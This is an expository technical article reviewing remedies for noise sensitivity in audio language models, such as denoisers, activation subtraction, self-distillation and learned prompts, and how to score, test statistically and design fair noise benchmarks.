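To make a model more robust to noise, developers can clean the recording first, alter the model's internal activity, train the model further or change its prompt. Researchers have tried all four on audio language models, mostly with small gains. A remedy may work only on noise similar to the noise used to develop it, and it may lower scores on clean recordings, so a good test includes both unfamiliar noise and clean speech.

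### Four denoisers in a classroom

For *RSA-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues ran four ready-made denoisers on the noisy mixtures before giving them to the models. The table shows Qwen2-Audio's results in the Classroom scene, with one added sound and then with four:

| Denoiser | Transcription (WER) | Spoken arithmetic | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% → 14.6% | 62% → 26% | 78.7% → 72.5% |
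| noisereduce | 12.9% → 55.7% | 29% → 4% | 76.1% → 63.8% |
| Audio-Denoising | 5.6% → 30.6% | 55% → 14% | 78.9% → 65.2% |
| RNNoise | 7.7% → 36.5% | 46% → 16% | 79.7% → 70.5% |
| DeepFilterNet | 7.7% → 32.6% | 44% → 18% | 81.3% → 72.7% |

Every denoiser made transcription and arithmetic worse at every noise level. With four sounds, denoising at least doubled the word error rate.

Denoising raised the score in ten of 96 comparisons (six tasks, four denoisers and four noise levels), so Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that even modern denoisers fail to beat the untreated audio. All ten gains are in emotion recognition, questions about a passage and spoken instructions, where a model judge gives partial credit. The largest came from DeepFilterNet, which raised the score on passages with one sound from 78.7% to 81.3%. That is higher than the model's 79.9%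 on clean speech, so at least some of the gain is probably chance.

The denoisers also had little room to help in the Classroom scene. One added sound barely raised the word error rate there, so even a perfect denoiser would have lowered it by less than a point. The noisereduce program targets steady noise, while coughs and keystrokes are intermittent. Zhang and colleagues also tested denoising in the Pasture scene, but not in Extreme Weather, where steady rain might suit noisereduce better, or in Outdoors, the hardest scene. They give no results for denoised clean speech.

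### How a cleaner recording can be harder to transcribe

A denoiser can remove quiet speech along with the noise. The noisereduce program divides a recording into small cells of time and frequency, and keeps a cell only if its magnitude |Y| passes a threshold:

|Y| > μ + λσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the noise in that frequency band, and λ sets how strict the filter is. If the noise averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 2, and λ is 1.5, the threshold is 13. A vowel at 40 passes, but a faint consonant at 12 becomes zero. A person may prefer the result because the hiss is gone. But a model can often use a faint consonant, as the low-pass filter test in *TELEVAL* suggested, and here the filter has removed it. Cells that switch on and off also leave abrupt edges, called artifacts, which are rare in natural speech.

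In *Focus Then Listen*, Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used two programs to separate speech from noise in one sentence at 5 dB, then gave each version to Audio Flamingo 3. The version closer to the clean recording by the usual signal measure had a word error rate of 3.6%, while the other had no errors. The program that produced the closer version had weakened a band of low frequencies that carries the pitch of the voice. This example shows that a better signal score doesn't guarantee a better transcript, but one sentence can't show how common this is.

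The broadest evidence that denoising can do harm comes from medical transcription. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) added hospital sounds, short bursts such as equipment beeps, or white noise to 500 mock consultations, each at three levels. They then transcribed every recording with and without first applying MetricGAN+, a denoiser trained to improve how speech sounds to people. The four transcription systems included Whisper, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Parrotlet-a, a medical model that joins Whisper's encoder to a language model.

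Denoising raised the word error rate in all 40 combinations of system and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. This error rate counts "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same. With hospital noise at 10 dB, denoising raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. In the loudest white noise, it raised Gemini's from 11.2% to 57.8%.

Chondhekar and colleagues also denoised the original recordings, which had no added noise. This raised error rates by an average of 2.1 points, about half the average rise of 4.3 points from denoising recordings with hospital sounds. Much of the harm from denoising in mild noise therefore seems to come from the processing itself. The study tested only one denoiser and no recorded noise louder than 10 dB, so denoising might still help in heavier noise.

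### Where denoising helps

Mixing some of the original recording back in can prevent much of the harm. Yin and colleagues give the model

α · separated speech + (1 − α) · original recording

With α at 0.5, a consonant that the separator deleted returns at half its amplitude. The noise also returns at half its amplitude, which is 6 dB quieter than before. At an SNR of −10 dB, the blend reduced word error rates for all three models, while the separated speech alone increased them:

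| Model | Original | Half and half | Separated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27.5% | 25.4% | 37.5% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 31.7% | 28.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 20.4% | 18.6% | 29.1% |

At 10 dB the blend made almost no difference, and on clean speech it changed the error rate by less than 0.1 points. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Yin and colleagues chose α by comparing results on the same benchmark. They also trained their separator on mixtures from −10 to 10 dB, the same range as the test.

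The method helps more when the task is to name background sounds and speech is the interference. Fun-Audio-Chat's score on this task rose from 21.3% to 32.0% when the sounds were 10 dB louder than the speech. But the system first needs a language model to work out from the written instruction which part of the audio the user wants. On harder questions about background sounds, the smaller of the two models tried always made the wrong choice and passed on the original mixture, so the method didn't help.

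Denoising tends to help weaker recognisers more. In *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a denoiser that chooses how to blend the original and denoised audio for each recording. On CHiME-4's live test recordings, it reduced the smallest Whisper model's word error rate from 35.0% to 26.1%, but the large model's only from 6.7% to 6.2%. An older denoiser in the same comparison lowered the smallest model's error rate by two percentage points but raised the large model's to 7.6%. A denoiser that improved the accuracy of older recognisers may therefore make a newer one less accurate.

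The live recordings make these results more convincing than most, although Shen and colleagues don't report results on clean speech. Their training noise came from a different collection, but they took the training speech from CHiME-4 and used its live development recordings to choose the final version. By contrast, *Latent-Level Enhancement with Flow Matching for Robust Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) uses CHiME-4 noise for both training and testing, at SNRs from −5 to 10 dB, so its test can't show how the denoiser handles unfamiliar places.

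None of these studies trains a denoiser and a recogniser together. Joint training could penalise the denoiser for removing sounds that the recogniser needs, whereas a measure of sound quality may not. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that trained a small adapter this way while leaving the recogniser unchanged. It is still unclear whether this approach would help a large audio language model.

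### Subtracting noise inside the model

*SEE*, which compared several noise types at −10 dB, also measures noise inside the model and tries to remove it there. Zhang, Tian and colleagues run clean recordings and pure noise through the model's encoder and record its activity, a long list of numbers for each moment of audio. They use a standard decomposition to find the main directions in which the activity varies for each set, then keep the noise directions that are nearly at right angles to every main clean direction.

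The measure, signal embedding energy (SEE), is the share of the activity that lies along those noise directions:

SEE = average over time of ‖aQ‖² / ‖a‖²

Here a is the activity at one moment and the columns of Q are the noise directions. The researchers average the result over the later layers of the encoder. Real activity has many dimensions, but a two-dimensional example shows the idea. If the activity is (3, 4) and the second axis is the noise direction, the share is 16/25, or 64%. (The published readings are often above 1, so they are presumably percentages.)

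The denoising method, SEEN, subtracts this part:

a′ = a − λ · aQQᵀ

With λ at its default of 1, the activity in the example becomes (3, 0). The model needs no retraining.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues report that SEEN beats four other denoisers by an average of 6.7%, but those denoisers usually did worse than leaving the audio untreated. At −10 dB, SEEN raised the share of answers that matched those given on clean audio by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points over untreated audio, or one to four of the 300 questions in each test. When applied to clean audio, it changed between 0.3% and 3.7% of the answers, though some changes may have been corrections.

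The gains are small partly because, as Zhang, Tian and colleagues point out, subtraction can't restore speech that the noise has covered. SEE is also an unreliable guide to whether a treatment has worked. On questions about environmental sounds, noise raised Qwen2.5-Omni's SEE from 0.67 to 2.73, and a wavelet denoiser lowered it to 0.37, below the clean level. Yet the share of clean-audio answers that were preserved fell from 70.7% to 63.0%. The reported correlation of 0.98 between SEE and performance comes from varying the noise level, which affects both, so it doesn't show that lowering SEE improves the answers.

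The researchers tested SEEN's effect on answers with the same four types of noise they had used to find the SEE directions: white noise, crowds, traffic and machines. For animals, showers and wind, they report only the SEE readings. *EchoDistill* retested SEEN on correct answers and found that it made almost no difference to two models and lowered the score of a third, Step-Audio-2-mini, by 3.3 points.

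### Training a model to match its own clean answers

*EchoDistill* trains a model to respond to noisy audio as it already does to clean audio. It starts with two copies of the model. The student receives a noisy recording and generates several possible answers. The teacher, which stays fixed, receives the clean recording and the student's answer so far. At each step, both copies assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), and training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

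The measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q · ln(q / p)

where q is the teacher's probability for each possible token and p is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "fifteen" 90% and "fifty" 10%, while the student gives each 50%. Then D is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, D falls to 0.04.

The teacher can be wrong even on clean audio, so the method also rewards correct answers. It adds a bonus for agreeing with the teacher only when the student's answer is correct. After training, developers discard the teacher, and the student takes the same amount of compute to run as the original model.

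On 3,600 multiple-choice questions at −10 dB, the training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 59.3% to 62.9%. It corrected 297 wrong answers but made 167 correct ones wrong. Accuracy on the clean versions rose from 76.6% to 77.6%, so the loss due to noise shrank from 17.2 points to 14.6. Ordinary training on noisy examples reached only 60.0% to 60.3% in noise, which suggests that the comparison with clean audio helps. The other two models gained only 0.2 and 0.9 points, and the researchers checked clean accuracy fully only for Qwen2.5-Omni.

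It is less clear that the trained model makes better use of noisy sound. On a subset of 1,200 questions, its accuracy in noise was 6.0 points higher than the original model's. When the researchers replaced the recordings with silence, it was still 4.3 points higher (59.3% against 55.0%). Much of the improvement may therefore come from better guesses from the question and answer options. Unrelated recordings lowered the trained model's accuracy by 6.4 points, so it does use the audio, but the original model lost almost as much (5.3 points).

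The benefit also depends on the noise level. On the same number of questions, the gain fell from 6.0 points at −10 dB to 1.2 at 0 dB and 0.1 at 5 dB, and at 10 dB the trained model did 1.3 points worse. In the hearing-aid recordings of Smeds and colleagues, speech in babble had an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 dB.

*EchoDistill* tests unfamiliar noise better than most of the other studies. It used ten types of noise in training and six others, including rain, typing and a crackling fire, in a separate test. Accuracy at −10 dB rose from 64.8% to 66.8%, but the average gain over −10, −5 and 0 dB was only 0.8 points and could be due to chance. Training with added noise didn't prepare the model for damage from rooms and telephone lines, as accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 points across 15 kinds of filtering, clipping, coding and reverberation.

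### Learning a prompt

*AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) trains a short prompt instead of changing the model. A language model turns each word of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. *AnchorPrompt* places eight extra vectors between the audio and the question, and training adjusts their values directly, so they needn't correspond to any words. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the eight vectors contain 28,672 numbers in total, less than 0.001% of the model's size.

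The training target is the answer the same model gives to the clean recording, even if that answer is wrong. If the recording is completely silent or has white noise at −20 dB, the target is a statement that the model cannot determine the answer. The training examples also include partly silenced recordings and deliberate attempts to mislead the model.

The next table shows accuracy averaged over three multiple-choice benchmarks. The noisy column combines results for white noise at 10 and 0 dB. The written instruction was to rely on audible evidence and to decline to answer if there wasn't enough.

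| Model | Prompt | Clean | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Original | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| | Written instruction | 57.3% | 49.3% |
| | AnchorPrompt | 70.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Original | 69.9% | 62.1% |
| | Written instruction | 68.3% | 60.4% |
| | AnchorPrompt | 75.2% | 73.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Original | 67.2% | 62.9% |
| | Written instruction | 67.3% | 63.5% |
| | AnchorPrompt | 66.9% | 63.2% |

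The learned prompt reduced Qwen3-Omni's loss from noise from 7.8 points to 2.2. This was the clearest drop in noise sensitivity from any of these remedies. Qwen2.5-Omni improved about as much on clean audio as on noisy audio, so its sensitivity barely changed. The original model declined to answer up to 16% of questions with clean audio, and the learned prompt almost eliminated these refusals, which probably explains part of its gain. The written instruction made it decline more often than the original. Audio Flamingo 3 hardly changed.

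The learned prompt had a larger effect when the audio held no usable evidence. Audio Flamingo 3 originally chose an answer to every question about silent recordings. With the learned prompt, it answered at most 6.7% of them and still declined almost no questions about clean audio. However, the training examples included silence and noise at −20 dB, so the result shows only that the model learned those two cases, and it may not recognise missing evidence in general. Mousavi and colleagues don't report accuracy at −10 dB, where deciding whether to answer would be harder.

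The test noise was also white noise, at levels used in training, so the results don't show whether the prompt would help with traffic or voices. The only acoustic condition not used in training was reverberation lasting one second. Compared with the original prompt, *AnchorPrompt* reduced the loss of accuracy in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and increased it in four.

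## Scoring a loss of performance

The same results can make a model look robust or fragile, depending on how the tester turns a clean score and a noisy score into a loss. Let C be the clean score, N the score in noise, and g the score that guessing would earn. Three common measures are:

- absolute loss = C − N
- share of the clean score retained = N / C
- chance-corrected loss = (C − N) / (C − g)

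The table applies them to the spoken arithmetic in *RSA-Bench*, with one outdoor sound added. A random number is almost never the right answer, so g is about zero.

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Absolute loss | Share retained | Chance-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 93% | 49% | 44 points | 53% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 91% | 63% | 28 points | 69% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 1% | 2 points | 33% | 67% |

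Phi-4 lost the fewest points only because its clean score was already close to zero. It looks worst of the three by the share of its clean score that it retained, but that figure is no more reliable, because it probably depends on two questions out of about 100. With one Pasture sound, Phi-4 got 5% of the sums right, which counts as retaining 167% of its clean score.

This floor effect also appears when noise pushes every model close to zero. With four outdoor sounds, GPT-4o-Audio and MERaLiON both got 3% of the sums right. GPT-4o-Audio lost 90 points and MERaLiON 71, but the difference comes entirely from their scores on clean audio.

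Chance correction matters more when guessing earns a high score. On recognising a speaker's gender, SALMONN fell from 82.4% to 59.7% with four outdoor sounds. If guessing earns 50%, its lead over chance shrank from 32.4 points to 9.7, a loss of 70%, even though it kept 72% of its raw score. The correction does not work for models that start below chance. Phi-4 fell from 38.7% on clean speech to 21.4% with four sounds, but the formula gives a loss of −152%, which would be a large improvement. Phi-4 probably scored so far below 50% because it often failed to name a gender at all.

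Changes in word error rate (WER) can also be scored as differences or ratios. One outdoor sound raised Qwen3-Omni's WER from 1.7% to 5.7% and Qwen-Turbo's from 23.8% to 28.0%. Both rose by about 4 percentage points, but Qwen3-Omni made 3.3 times as many errors as before and Qwen-Turbo only 1.2 times as many. Qwen-Turbo looks far more robust by the ratio, but that depends on its clean WER of 23.8%, which is almost certainly wrong.

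### When the clean baseline is wrong

Zhang and colleagues report clean WERs of 23.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 23.8% for Qwen-Turbo and 50.0% for GPT-4o-Audio on LibriSpeech's audiobook readings. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives 1.8% on the easier half of the LibriSpeech test recordings and 3.4% on the harder half. *OmniVinci* (2025), a report on a rival model, lists the same two figures, probably copied from the Qwen report. In *AHELM*, the WER was 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 9.5% and 11.3% for two versions of GPT-4o Audio, and 16.3% for the smaller GPT-4o mini Audio. Even if Zhang and colleagues tested the mini version, as their list of models suggests, 50% is far too high.

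GPT-4o-Audio solved 93% of the spoken sums and Qwen2.5-Omni 89%, which requires recognizing nearly every number. The models clearly could recognize the words, so the errors must come mainly from what the models wrote or how the researchers scored it.

Replies that add words to the transcript are a plausible cause of the rise in Qwen2.5-Omni's WER from 1.8% to 23.3%. *AHELM* prompted models to respond with only the transcript, but Qwen2-Audio began with "The speech is in English, saying". Those six words add 30 points to the WER of a 20-word sentence, so about seven in ten replies would need a preface of that length to produce the rise. If the added comments were longer, fewer replies would need them. One in ten would be enough if each reply had a WER of 229%, like the one with the comment on the fading lotus.

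Formatting could have a similar effect, but chatty replies are the better explanation, although only the full transcripts could confirm this. If the scoring program treats "water." and "water" as different words, a 20-word sentence with a capital letter, two commas and a full stop could contain four false errors, a WER of 20%. But the researchers probably did standardise the text, because the lotus reply is all in lower case, has no punctuation, and includes the odd phrase "life is beauty", which looks like "life's beauty" after a program expanded the contraction. The same scoring also gave Phi-4 and Qwen3-Omni plausible error rates of 1.7% on clean audio.

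Suppose the extra 21.5 points in Qwen2.5-Omni's clean WER come from chatty replies, and that noise doesn't change how often it gives them. One outdoor sound raised its measured WER from 23.3% to 28.9%. Subtracting 21.5 from both gives a rise from 1.8% to 7.4%. The absolute rise is still 5.6 points, but the ratio of noisy to clean WER changes from 1.2 to 4.1. If noise does change how chatty the model is, the absolute rise is wrong too.

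### Failures that an average hides

Qwen3-Omni's average WER of 557% with four outdoor sounds could mean that every transcript was about that bad, or that nine in ten had a WER of 20% and the rest averaged about 5,400%. Someone using the model for live captions would have a very different experience in each case.

Tay and colleagues plot a curve of the 90th-percentile WER, the level that nine in ten clips stay at or below. For Qwen2-Audio on read speech, it rose faster than the overall error rate as reverberation increased. They mark the "elbow" where the rise accelerates and suggest using it as a limit beyond which a product might decline to transcribe. This limit is rough because the benchmark has only three strengths of reverberation, and a curve can bend sharply while the errors are still tolerable. The 90th percentile also misses rarer failures, so it can look normal even if 8% of transcripts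 run on for pages.

Tay and colleagues also measure a hallucination error rate, the share of transcripts in which the system changed the meaning or made it up. This rate can be much higher or lower than the ordinary error rate. On Chinese speech mixed with another language, Nova 2 had an error rate of 33.7% but a hallucination rate of 68.4%. On short Japanese clips, Whisper had an error rate of 154.1% but a hallucination rate of only 9.4%, probably because a few very long transcripts produced most of the errors. The hallucination rate also includes some ordinary mishearing. One of the examples is "no I can" transcribed as "no I can't", which reverses the meaning but could be a misheard word.

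For software that acts on speech, counting how often a transcript preserves the important values is more useful than measuring WER. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a set of 300 recordings of people at work, with 1,482 marked values such as phone numbers, file paths and options for computer commands. Whisper Large V3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet 78.8%.

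Even a high share of correct values can leave many requests unusable. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, found that the best system on Voice Code Bench preserved 91.4% of the values but succeeded on only 67.7% of the tasks. There are about 4.9 values in each recording. If a task succeeds only when every value is right, and the errors are independent, the expected success rate is

0.914^4.9 ≈ 64%

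which is close to the actual result. The errors were also concentrated in certain kinds of value. Systems got 98% to 99% of dates, plain numbers and percentages right, so they must have done much worse on some of the others.

Voice Code Bench doesn't add noise, but testers could add it to the same recordings and count how many more values go missing. For conversations, they would also need to score how the agent handled a missing value, as TRACE does.

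### Can a model judge measure the loss?

Exact values are fairly easy to check, but free-form answers usually need a person or a model judge. *AHELM* compared GPT-4o's ratings of 197 answers with human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The ratings matched exactly on 50.8% of answers and were within one point of each other on 83.8%. The paper also reports a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.84. Its published counts give about 0.74 with the usual quadratic weighting, which is still reasonable agreement.

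GPT-4o, the judge, gave lower scores than people did, especially to good answers. People gave 58 answers full marks, and GPT-4o gave full marks to only 29 of those. A judge that took the same amount off every answer would do little harm in a noise test, because the deduction would cancel when the tester subtracted the noisy score from the clean one. But if noise makes a model's answers more hesitant or wordy, and the judge marks them down for that style, the measured loss will include the penalty.

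Choosing another judge can change the scores considerably. *AHELM* reports agreement with human ratings ranging from a kappa of 0.51 for a small Llama model to 0.84 for GPT-4o. Testers should therefore use the same version of the judge to score answers to clean and noisy audio. Zhong and Bezzam use a fixed version of an open model, which anyone can run again later.

A judge's score also depends on the reference answer. One spoken instruction in *RSA-Bench* asks for the genus of a connected graph with seven vertices and ten edges. The genus is the smallest number of handles a surface needs so that the graph can be drawn on it without crossings. The reference answer is 0, and the judge called it accurate, but the question has no single answer. Some of these graphs can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossings, but a graph that joins each of three points to each of three others, with a seventh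 point attached by one line, can't. A model that correctly replied "this cannot be determined" would probably get zero, because the judge's instructions give no points for refusing to commit.

### Wording of questions and answer options

Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge, but their wording can affect scores as much as noise does. In *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) tested four models on three benchmarks, changing the text but not the audio. They used all 24 orders of the four answer options and several rewordings of the questions and options.

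On MMAU, a benchmark of speech, music and other sounds, Kimi-Audio's accuracy ranged from 58.9% to 71.1% depending on the order of the options. Rewording the wrong options had a larger effect, with Audio Flamingo 2's accuracy ranging from 27.1% to 63.0%. The new wordings were usually longer, and the models seemed biased toward long options. Audio Flamingo 2 chose the longest option 52% of the time, although that option was correct only 45% of the time. Rewording the correct answers usually raised accuracy, as expected from a bias toward longer options.

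Using the same wording for clean and noisy recordings removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all. A model that can't hear the recording well may rely more on the text, so a question with a long correct option could seem unusually robust to noise. Testers can check for this by measuring the loss with several wordings and reporting how much it varies. They can do the same with the instructions in transcription tests, since rewording the prompt changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on Chinese children's speech a lot.

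López and colleagues also propose a correctness rate, which counts a question only if the model gets it right in every version. Over the 24 orders of the answer options on MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 had an average accuracy of 72.8% and a correctness rate of 63%. Kimi-Audio averaged 63.8% but had a correctness rate of 33%, so many of its correct answers depended on the order of the options. The correctness rate falls as testers add versions. A model with a 90% chance of being right each time, independently, would pass seven versions 48% of the time and 24 versions 8% of the time. Correctness rates are therefore comparable only when they are based on the same number of versions.

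### Answers that don't need the audio

A model can also score well in noise because it can answer the questions without the audio. López and colleagues gave only the questions and options to text-only language models. Gemma 3 got 48.3% right on MMAU, where random choice would get 25.7%. On MMAR, a benchmark with more mixtures of sounds, it got 35.8%, barely above the 33.0% for random choice. The size of the problem therefore depends on the benchmark. On *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical speech and body sounds, three audio language models all did substantially worse when researchers removed the audio.

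A text-only model may score low because it refuses to answer, not because the questions need audio. In *ESCUCHA* (2026), a benchmark of Spanish speech, a text-only Qwen model got 41.0% right, against 23.1% for random choice. A larger Gemma 4 model got only 23.8%, but it refused to answer 53% of the questions, and each refusal counted as wrong. It got about half of the remaining questions right. Some of those may have been easier than average, but its overall score still greatly understates how much the text reveals about the answers.

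The best control is to test the same audio language model without audio. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) measures what share of its full score a model keeps in this test. The researchers leave the audio out instead of replacing it with silence, because Li, Lin and Lee found that silence can change a model's answers. They also test the text-only model on which the audio model is based, to see whether audio training changed how it answers from text.

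The score without usable audio is often a better value for g in the chance-corrected formula than random choice. In *EchoDistill*, Qwen2.5-Omni kept 77% of its clean score in severe noise, but it also got 55.0% of the questions right with silence in place of the recordings. With g at 55.0%, the loss is

(76.6 − 59.3) / (76.6 − 55.0) = 80%

Noise removed about four fifths of the benefit of having the audio. This figure is approximate because the silent test used only a third of the questions, and the score with silence may differ from the score with no audio.

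### Paired tests and sample size

Noise tests have a statistical advantage, because the model answers the same questions with and without noise. Questions that it gets right both times or wrong both times say nothing about whether noise did harm, so only the questions that change matter. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends McNemar's test for this kind of paired data:

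χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of answers that go from right to wrong, and c is the number that go from wrong to right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

Suppose the arithmetic test in *RSA-Bench* has 100 questions. GPT-4o-Audio got seven wrong on clean speech, so at most seven could turn right in noise, and b would then be 51. Even in that case, χ² is 44² / 58, or 33, which is overwhelming evidence of a loss. Phi-4 had only three correct answers to lose. Either two turned wrong, or all three did and another turned right, so χ² is 2 or 1. Its two-point loss isn't significant either way. (With so few changes, an exact version of the test would be better, but it gives the same verdict.)

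A tester can also work out in advance how many questions are needed. If d is the share of answers that change and δ is the net loss, a standard approximation is

n = ( 1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − δ²) )² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real loss of this size, at 80%, which many researchers treat as the minimum. Suppose that 10% of answers turn wrong and 5% turn right, so that d is 0.15 and δ is 0.05. Then

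n = (0.759 + 0.323)² / 0.0025 ≈ 470

The tester therefore needs about 470 questions, each in a clean and a noisy version. If the clean and noisy conditions used different questions, with accuracies of 70% and 65% respectively, the test would need nearly 1,400 questions per condition. With only 100 pairs, and still 15% of answers changing between versions, the test could reliably detect only losses of about 11 points or more.

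The required number roughly doubles, to about 940, if 30% of answers change. It also roughly doubles if the aim is to show that one model loses five points more than another, because both losses are uncertain. For this comparison, the tester should subtract one model's loss from the other's on every question and test the average difference. Testing each model's loss separately doesn't show whether the losses differ, because one could be just significant and the other just short of it even though they are almost equal.

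Making more noisy copies of the same recordings adds less evidence than it seems to. If a speaker in *RSA-Bench* mumbles a number, all 16 noisy copies of that recording contain the same mumble. Treating the copies as independent would make the results look more certain than they are, so the analysis should group them by recording. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how to plan and analyse language model tests of this kind.

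Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and if all eleven were equally good, about three pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired analysis to any number of models, including for tests with related questions. The paper applies the method to six models and 1,497 shared questions, and concludes that a ranking is credible only if the analysis pairs the questions and accounts for the number of comparisons.

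### Combining the tasks

*AHELM* combines all its tasks into one number, the mean win rate. This is the chance that a model beats another model picked at random on the same test, averaged over tests. A win means the same thing whether the test measures accuracy, translation quality or WER, so *AHELM* can combine the results without converting units.

A disadvantage of win rates is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one. In *AHELM*'s noise test, the cascades in second and third place had WERs of 4.6% and 4.7%, and their win rates differed by 0.06. The difference in win rate was the same between Qwen2.5-Omni and the next model down, which had WERs of 10.3% and 17.1%. A model's win rate also depends on which other models are in the comparison. *AHELM* includes two nearly identical versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a model that beats one of them usually gets two wins.

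Averaging the losses preserves their size, but it can give a different winner. The table shows the points that two models lost in *RSA-Bench* with one outdoor sound:

| Task | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Speaker's emotion | 13.1 | 30.1 |
| Spoken arithmetic | 28.0 | 40.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Spoken instructions | 12.4 | 7.8 |
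| Average | 11.4 | 15.6 |

Qwen-Turbo lost less performance on three of the five tasks, so it would rank higher by win rate, but Qwen3-Omni had the smaller average loss. One of Qwen-Turbo's three leads, on passages, is less than half a point and could easily be due to chance.

The average loss across tasks treats a point of partial credit from a judge as equal to a percentage point of correct sums, and arithmetic influences it most because its losses are largest. Adding transcription would skew the average much more, since Qwen3-Omni's WER rose by more than 550 points with four sounds. Dividing each loss by the clean score, or by the clean score minus chance, puts the tasks on a more similar scale but brings back the floor effects that made Phi-4's results meaningless.

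Ayllon and colleagues argue for reporting a profile of a model's abilities instead of a single score. In this example, a profile would show that 90% of Qwen-Turbo's total loss came from emotion and arithmetic. Those losses would hardly matter to someone who wanted to ask it questions about recorded lectures.

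## What a fair multi-task suite should include

None of the benchmarks described so far combines several tasks, several kinds of noise, matched clean recordings and a wide range of speakers. A suite that did would need to be fair in three senses:

- Fairness to systems means that every system gets the same recordings and comparable instructions, and that none has trained on the test.
- Fairness to tasks means that every task still has a valid answer in noise and enough items to detect a loss, and that no task dominates the total.
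- Fairness to people means that the recordings include the kinds of people who will use the systems, and that the results show whether noise harms some of them more than others.

These aims conflict, most obviously over private audio. Saini and colleagues never release their recordings, which stops developers from training on them but also excludes models that run only on a company's servers. Ayllon and colleagues also keep their test sets private, but they ranked the commercial service ElevenLabs Scribe, so their audio presumably passed through its servers. One compromise is to record two private sets in the same way. The tester never shares the first, and uses the second to test models on company servers, replacing it after each round. The tester also runs downloadable models on both sets to check whether they are equally hard.

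Secrecy can also hide unfairness to some groups of speakers. According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), the leaderboard now has 11 private sets of English speech from two data companies, about 30 hours in total. It doesn't publish a score for each set, so that developers can't target a particular accent or supplier. It averages the Australian, Canadian, Indian and British sets as "non-US". Suppose a system gets 15% of words wrong on the two Indian sets and 6% on the other four. The published average would be 9%, and readers couldn't tell that the system was much less accurate for Indian speakers. Publishing the separate scores when a set is retired would at least reveal the problem later.

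Careful quality control can make a benchmark less fair to some speakers. Saini and colleagues rejected 26% of their recordings, partly for mispronunciations and hesitations. This makes the transcripts more reliable, but real users hesitate too. Keeping those recordings and correcting the transcripts to match what people said would make the transcripts reliable without excluding these speakers.

### When noise changes the right answer

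Ivry and colleagues, who proposed TRACE, separate damage to the audio that leaves the answer intact from damage that removes the evidence or changes the answer. For example, a dog's quiet bark behind "transfer fifteen dollars" leaves the amount audible, but a loud bark over "fifteen" may mask it. If the question is how many animals are in the recording, the bark changes the answer by adding one.

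| Effect of the noise | Correct response | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Answer intact | The same answer as on clean audio | Right or wrong; needless questions and refusals count as wrong |
| Evidence missing from a live request | Ask for the missing detail | Full marks for asking; none for guessing, even correctly |
| Evidence missing from a recording of other people | Say that the recording doesn't reveal the answer | Full marks for declining; none for guessing |
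| Answer changed | The new answer | Score against the new answer |

In transcription, a model should mark a gap where a word is inaudible. The rest of the transcript can still earn credit, and any word the model invents to fill the gap counts as an error. The instructions should allow models to ask, decline or mark a gap, and should be the same for clean and noisy audio.

*Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven audio language models on questions whose answers were either audible or covered. On the easier of two sets, Gemini 2.5 scored 99.5% when the answer was audible and 63% when it was missing. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 77.3% and 1.0%, respectively. Accuracy on answerable questions is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will notice missing evidence.

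Their scoring gives full marks for a request for clarification, half marks for a general refusal and none for a guess. This suits live requests better than recordings. In one of their examples, noise covers the second speaker's favourite food. A user asking about somebody else's conversation can't supply the missing word, so "the recording doesn't say" deserves full marks. The prompt also told models to answer from the audio, without mentioning that they could ask for clarification.

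Removing a word completely takes some care. When Huang and colleagues covered a longer stretch around the answer, most models handled the missing evidence better. The longer gap may have been easier to detect, or the shorter one may have left traces of the word. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) silenced an extra 120 milliseconds around each chosen number and also silenced every other mention of that number in the clip. In a simulated room, the tester should silence the word before adding reverberation, because its echoes can otherwise continue after the gap ends.

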